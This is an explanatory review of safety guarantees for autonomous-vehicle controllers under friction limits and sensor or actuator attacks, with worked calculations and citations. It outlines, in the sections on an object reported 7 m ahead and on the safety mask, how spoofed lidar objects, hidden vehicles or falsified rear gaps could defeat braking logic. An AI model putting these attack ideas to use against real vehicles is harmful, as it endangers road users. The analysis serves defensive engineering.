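On dry asphalt with $\mu=0.8$, the tires can provide about 7.8 m/s² of total acceleration for braking and cornering combined. A car cornering at 6 m/s² has only about 5 m/s² left for braking. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *VLM-CASE* that snow can cut friction by half or more. If snow reduces the car's own braking in the RSS example from 6 to 2.25 m/s² and the lead car's from 8 to 3 m/s², the required gap rises from 30.0 m to 58.8 m, even when every measurement is correct.

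Actuators also take time to respond. At 25 m/s, a brake delay of 0.2 seconds adds 5 m to the stopping distance, and a steering motor can turn the wheels only at a limited rate. *Guaranteeing Consistency in a Motion Planning and Control Architecture* (Polack, Altché and colleagues, 2018) limits its planner to accelerations between −8 and 6 m/s² and a steering rate of 0.5 radians (about 29 degrees) per second.

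Many planners leave out tyre forces and use the *kinematic bicycle model*, which replaces each pair of wheels with a single wheel on the car's centreline. Let $V$ be the speed, $\psi$ the heading, $\delta$ the steering angle, and $l_f$ and $l_r$ the distances from the centre of gravity to the front and rear axles. The car's position $(X,Y)$ and heading change as

$$\dot X=V\cos(\psi+\beta),\qquad \dot Y=V\sin(\psi+\beta),\qquad \dot\psi=\frac{V}{l_r}\sin\beta,$$

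$$\beta=\arctan\left(\frac{l_r}{l_f+l_r}\tan\delta\right).$$

The angle $\beta$ is the difference between the car's heading and its direction of travel. The planner's inputs are the acceleration $\dot V$ and the steering rate $\dot\delta$.

In this model, a car always goes where its wheels point, so it can take any bend at any speed. Polack and colleagues found that the model stays accurate only while the sideways acceleration is below $0.5\mu g$. They therefore limit the steering angle to

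$$\delta_{\max}(V)=\arctan\left[\left(1+\frac{l_f}{l_r}\right)\tan\left(\arcsin\frac{\mu g\,l_r}{2V^2}\right)\right].$$

For a car with $l_f=l_r=1.4$ m and $\mu=0.8$, the steering-angle limit is 24 degrees at 5 m/s but only 1 degree at 25 m/s. *A Simple Dynamic Model for Aggressive, Near-Limits Trajectory Planning* (2017) warns that kinematic planners may produce trajectories the car can't follow, or make it drive too cautiously because their safety margins are too large.

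This problem rarely shows up in ordinary driving, but it may in an emergency manoeuvre. If the sideways acceleration follows a sine wave, moving sideways by a distance $d$ in time $T$ requires a peak acceleration of $2\pi d/T^2$. For a 3.5 m lane change, the peak is 1.4 m/s² over four seconds. Over two seconds it is 5.5 m/s², which is outside the model's valid range, and over 1.5 seconds it is 9.8 m/s², which is more than dry tyres can provide.

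### An object reported 7 m ahead

The laser attacks described earlier create a false vehicle 5 to 8 m ahead. If a car travelling at 15 m/s receives a report of a stationary object 7 m ahead, stopping in time requires

$$\frac{15^2}{2\times7}\approx16\ \text{m/s}^2 ,$$

roughly twice what dry tyres can give. A brake delay of 0.2 seconds uses up 3 m of the distance and raises the requirement to 28 m/s². No controller can stop the car before the reported position, whether the object is real or not.

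Steering around the object would not work either. The car reaches it in 0.47 seconds. In that time, the car would move sideways only 0.87 m even with an immediate lateral acceleration of 8 m/s², and about 0.55 m at the steering rate above. Neither distance is enough to avoid a vehicle directly ahead.

*Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a similar limit in simulation. Strategies that included steering avoided 81 per cent of collisions, compared with 45 per cent for emergency stopping alone. But when the time to collision was 0.7 seconds or less, no strategy avoided more than 27 per cent.

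The car still has to decide whether to brake. If the object is real, braking at 8 m/s² reduces the impact speed from 15 to 10.6 m/s, which halves the energy of the crash. If the object is not there and the car brakes to a stop, a driver following one second behind may hit it. If that driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s², they would hit the stationary car at about 12 m/s.

Let $p$ be the probability that the object is real and $q$ the probability that another car is following that closely. If harm is proportional to the square of the impact speed, braking is better when

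$$112\,p>146\,(1-p)\,q .$$

Here 112 is the reduction in squared impact speed from braking for a real object, and 146 is the squared speed of the rear-end crash. Braking is better when $p$ exceeds 57 per cent if a car is certainly following, or 12 per cent if $q$ is 10 per cent. This comparison is only a rough guide because it leaves out what happens to the following car when the object is real.

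However, the car can brake hard and release the brakes early instead of stopping completely. It reaches the reported position after about 0.55 seconds of braking, and if it has hit nothing by then, it can release the brakes at 10.6 m/s. The driver behind then has to slow by only 4.4 m/s and would avoid a collision, ending up about 8 m away. Braking this way gives most of the protection against a real object, with much less risk if the report is false.

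An attacker could keep the false vehicle 7 m ahead as the car moves. The false vehicle would then appear to travel at the car's speed, so the car would need to drop back gradually rather than make an emergency stop. The RSS rule would still require firm braking because 7 m is below its safe distance.

### When no permitted action remains

Even with correct observations, a predictive controller can also drive into a situation with no safe way out. Suppose it plans two seconds ahead and the car is travelling at 25 m/s towards a stationary lorry 53 m away. A plan to hold that speed ends 3 m short of the lorry, so the controller accepts it. A tenth of a second later the lorry is 50.5 m away, but stopping at 6 m/s² takes 52 m. A collision is now unavoidable, but the controller may keep finding acceptable two-second plans for a while.

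Recursive feasibility guarantees that if the car has a safe plan now, it will have another at the next step. Planners usually ensure this by restricting where each plan may end. *Unifying Decision Making and Trajectory Planning in Automated Driving* (2026) requires the plan to end in a state from which full braking would stop the car without a collision. At the next step, the car can follow the rest of the old plan and then brake, so it always has at least one safe option. *Recursively Feasible Stochastic Model Predictive Control for Time-Varying Linear Systems* (2024) reports a simulation in which a car without such a restriction reached states near the edge of the road from which it could not recover.

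*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) points out that this guarantee also requires the controller's model and its updates to match the real system and its sensors. An attacker can break that condition, for example by hiding a vehicle from the perceived state until it is 7 m ahead. The old plan may then lead straight into the vehicle, and braking at the end of that plan is too late. *A Step-by-step Guide on Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2025) restores the guarantee for bounded measurement errors by tightening the constraints in proportion to the error, but a vehicle that suddenly appears is outside any such bound.

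When the controller in *DRCC-LPVMPC* (2026) finds no feasible plan from the latest measured state, it plans from the state it predicted one step earlier. This could help if the measurement is false, but if the measurement is correct, the new plan starts from the wrong state.

Barrier functions have the same problem with limited inputs. The earlier following rule required a gap of 2 m plus the distance travelled in one second. With the object reported 7 m ahead of a car at 15 m/s, its filter demands

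$$u\le-15+0.5\,(7-15-2)=-20\ \text{m/s}^2 .$$

Even if the car first detected the stationary object at the permitted gap of 17 m, the filter would require braking at 15 m/s². The rule works when two cars travel at similar speeds, but it ignores the car's braking distance, so it is not a valid barrier when the closing speed is large.

Autenrieb, Spiller and Jha (2026), in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Input-Constrained Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact test for a single barrier condition. Write the condition as $a^\top u\ge b$ and let each input $u_i$ lie between $u_{\min,i}$ and $u_{\max,i}$. A permitted input exists if and only if

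$$b\le\sum_i\max\{a_iu_{\min,i},\ a_iu_{\max,i}\}.$$

In the example, $a=-1$ and $b=20$, while the right-hand side is 8 for a car that can brake at 8 m/s². The test fails, so the car needs a fallback.

The test can also include actuator rate limits. If braking can change by at most 2 m/s² per control step, a coasting car cannot brake at 4 m/s² in the next step. Autenrieb and colleagues stress that a car that passes the test now may fail it later.

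Allowing for measurement error makes infeasibility more likely. In the earlier measurement-robust example, the car needed to brake at 2 m/s² in the worst case, but the general formula required 4.3 m/s². On snow with $\mu=0.3$, the tyres can provide only about 2.9 m/s², so the car cannot satisfy the formula even though a safe action exists. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) similarly notes that a working barrier function may have no measurement-robust version, especially as the error grows.

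Xu, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Collision Avoidance and Feasibility Guarantees through an Uncertainty Aware Pipeline*, try to avoid the problem by calculating collision risks before planning. Their software draws a rectangular safe region in the car's lane, and the planner aims for a point inside it. In simulations of a junction without traffic lights, the car never collided and the planner always found a plan. The car collided in 36 per cent of runs with a planner that ignored uncertainty, and in 10 per cent with one that put probability limits directly into its calculations.

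These are good results for random errors, but the feasibility argument is incomplete. Xu and colleagues argue that a plan always exists because a straight path between two points in the rectangle stays inside it. This ignores stopping distance, since a car at 15 m/s cannot stop inside a rectangle that ends 7 m ahead.

### A guarantee against attacks that grow without limit

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Safe and Resilient Control of Automated and Human-Driven Vehicles*, present a lane-change controller for attacks that grow exponentially. (This is a third Zhang group, at the University of Connecticut.) Here the sensors are accurate and the attacker adds a false amount $\gamma$ to the acceleration command. The controller first calculates a safe command $u^s$ with barrier functions, then subtracts an estimate $\hat\gamma$ of the false amount, so the car's actual acceleration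 is

$$\dot v=u^s-\hat\gamma+\gamma .$$

The estimate acts to reduce any difference between the car's speed and its desired speed. It grows exponentially with the accumulated speed error, which lets it catch up with the attack. If the attack grows at rate $\kappa$ and the controller adapts at rate $\alpha$, the average speed error has to be about $\kappa/\alpha$ for the estimate to grow as fast as the attack.

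In simulation, an automated car changed lanes in about 6.5 seconds between other vehicles, including one whose driver behaved randomly, and stayed within its safety limits. An earlier controller without the compensation violated a safety limit after about 2.2 seconds and abandoned the manoeuvre.

The paper limits the commanded acceleration to between −7 and 3.3 m/s², but the controller applies this limit only to $u^s$. It then subtracts $\hat\gamma$, and Zhang and colleagues do not show that the result stays within the limit. In their simulation, the false amount for the lane-changing car is $5e^{\kappa t}\cos(5t)$. At 0.63 seconds, it reduces the acceleration by at least 5 m/s². Cancelling it would require a command of at least 5 m/s², which exceeds the 3.3 m/s² limit.

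Whether this matters on a real car depends on what the attacker controls. If the attacker changes a number on its way to the motor and brakes, the controller can send a large opposite number, and the sum may be an ordinary command. If the attacker controls the brakes themselves, the correction needs physical force. A false braking command that starts at 5 m/s² and doubles every second would exceed 8 m/s² in about 0.7 seconds, when the brakes would be fully on and no acceleration command could cancel them.

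The proof also assumes that the barrier calculation always has a solution, although the paper identifies the loss of such solutions as the main danger of these attacks. Its speed result shows only that the error eventually stays within some limit, which does not guarantee a safe gap. Zhang and colleagues leave actuator dynamics, sensor noise and communication delays to future work.

### A safety mask and the state it reads

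A simpler safety filter removes the dangerous actions from a short list. *Toward Trustworthy Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles* (He, Huang and Lv, 2024) combines such a filter with adversarial training. The policy chooses between five actions: keeping the car's current state, accelerating, slowing down, or moving to the left or right lane. During training, an adversary changes the observations to alter the policy's choice as much as possible, and also perturbs how the environment responds.

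The filter, called a *safety mask*, uses a version of the RSS distance that allows for braking that builds up gradually. If the gap ahead is too short, the mask sets the probability of accelerating to zero. If a gap in the next lane is too short, it sets the probability of moving into that lane to zero.

The mask can protect the car from false observations only if it reads an input the attacker has not changed. He and colleagues write this input as $s$, their symbol for the unaltered state, whereas the policy receives an altered state $\tilde s$ in the attack tests. They do not state explicitly whether the mask reads $s$ or $\tilde s$ during those tests.

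If the mask uses the true state, the results show what a filter can do with a trustworthy second source of data. If it uses the altered state, it is subject to the same error as the original RSS check.

He and colleagues tested the system in SUMO at three traffic densities. They compared it with OARL, the 2022 lane-change method from He, Yang and colleagues, and with three ordinary learning methods. The table gives average speeds in m/s. Each collision figure appears to cover ten drives, since the worst method averaged 9.92 collisions.

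| Traffic | Attack | OARL speed | Masked policy speed | OARL collisions | Masked policy collisions |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Low density | No | 33.04 | 32.88 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Low density | Yes | 32.83 | 32.02 | 0.22 | 0 |
| Normal density | No | 32.30 | 31.23 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Normal density | Yes | 32.72 | 29.87 | 0.74 | 0 |
| High density | No | 31.65 | 30.90 | 2.18 | 0 |
| High density | Yes | 31.98 | 30.59 | 1.58 | 0 |

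The masked policy had no collisions in any condition. In normal traffic, it was 3 per cent slower than OARL when there was no attack and 9 per cent slower under attack. Part of this difference may come from the training method rather than the mask. In a separate motorway-merging test, the masked policy was faster than OARL and merged successfully every time.

In dense traffic, OARL had fewer collisions under attack than without one. The attack was designed to change the policy's choices, so these results do not show how the mask would perform against an attack designed to cause collisions.

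The mask also enforces only part of the RSS response. When the gap ahead is too short, the mask forbids accelerating but still allows the car to keep its speed. The policy can brake at no more than 2 m/s², so the car needs 156 m to stop from 25 m/s, while a lead car braking at 8 m/s² from the same speed stops in 39 m.

The mask also forbids slowing down when the gap behind is too short. With vehicles close on all sides, the only action left is to keep going, even towards a stopped car. The zero collisions therefore depend partly on how gently the other simulated cars drove. If the mask reads altered data, an attacker could prevent the car from braking by making the vehicle behind appear closer. He and colleagues acknowledge that they give no theoretical guarantee of safety.

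They also tested the trained policies on Hunter, a low-speed robot vehicle, in an empty 8 m by 8 m space. The attack began halfway through each run. All five masked policies and four of the five OARL policies kept driving straight, while most of the policies trained by ordinary methods turned. The test shows that the trained policy can resist altered observations on real hardware, but it could not show whether the mask prevents collisions because the space had no obstacles.

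### What extra distance costs

For cars of length $L$ travelling at speed $v$ with gaps of $s$, the flow in one lane is

$$\frac{3600\,v}{s+L}\ \text{vehicles per hour}.$$

The table applies this to 5 m cars at 25 m/s, using the gaps calculated earlier.

| What the gap allows for | Gap (m) | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---:|---:|
| No measurement error | 30.0 | 2,570 |
| Gap error of 3.5 m | 33.5 | 2,340 |
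| Gap error of 3.5 m and speed error of 2 m/s | 39.5 | 2,020 |
| Lead car hidden for one second | 66.0 | 1,270 |
| Lead car hidden for three seconds | 146 | 600 |

Allowing for the gap error costs 9 per cent of the lane's capacity, and allowing for both errors costs 21 per cent.

These losses apply only where cars would otherwise drive at the minimum gap. At this speed, cars following the Intelligent Driver Model settle at a gap of 48 m, which gives about 1,700 vehicles per hour, so a margin of 39.5 m would not slow steady traffic. Margins for hidden vehicles would slow it because they exceed 48 m.

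Lane changes become difficult sooner. In the earlier examples, a car needed 30.0 m in front and 37.7 m behind, and allowing for both errors increased these distances to 39.5 m and 47.7 m. With the car's own length included, the gap it needs in the next lane grows from about 73 m to 92 m. If gaps in that lane followed an exponential distribution with a mean of 48 m, about a third of the previously usable gaps would be too short.

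The losses of progress measured in driving simulators are smaller. IGCARL drove about 4 per cent slower than the fastest method in its comparison, and the perception-contract correction made trips 2.8 per cent longer. These figures come from short scenarios with one controlled car. They do not include the delay to other traffic if every car on a motorway left more space.

### Being cautious only where it matters

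Much of the lost progress is avoidable because most decisions are far from the safety threshold. With possible errors of 3.5 m and 2 m/s, a car travelling at 25 m/s with a reported gap of 60 m is safe in every possible state. A reported gap of 20 m fails the safety check with or without the error margin. The margin changes the decision only when the reported gap is between 30.0 and 39.5 m. A filter that acts only in this range leaves the ordinary planner in control the rest of the time.

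Rober and colleagues train a neural network to choose the margin. The network first learns from a filter that allows for the worst possible drift in the safety condition. Further training in simulation then reduces the margin where the vehicle is safer than it needs to be. A four-legged robot using the network crossed a field of obstacles despite position errors that led to collisions with a standard filter. The learned margin has no formal guarantee, and an attacker might look for states where it is too small.

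Larger margins can also cause problems for the actuators. Nanayakkara and colleagues warn that setting the robustness terms of their barrier function too high can make the control input fluctuate sharply when the state changes slightly. Brakes and steering motors with limited rates may not be able to follow these commands.

Adjusting the limits to current conditions can also help the car make more progress. Yang and colleagues' system uses a vision-language model to classify the road as dry, wet or snow-covered, then sets the friction limit and following distance to match. In simulation, the car completed every trial. But an attacker could falsify the road classification too, and if snow were classified as dry road, the car would rely on grip it did not have. The model updates every two seconds, during which a car at 25 m/s travels 50 m.

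*Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) presents a planner that learns how nearby drivers behave and plans for the range of movements it has observed, rather than every movement physically possible. The planner keeps a fallback trajectory ready, and the paper proves recursive feasibility if drivers stay within the learned range. The paper also assumes that drivers do not make deliberately adversarial manoeuvres beyond the planning horizon.

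An attacker could exploit this kind of learning by behaving normally until the margins shrink. Ten minutes of accurate sensor readings may only mean that the attack has not started. The car has better grounds for reducing its margin when an independent measurement, such as a radar reading that agrees with the lidar, confirms the current gap. It should restore the full margin as soon as that confirmation stops.
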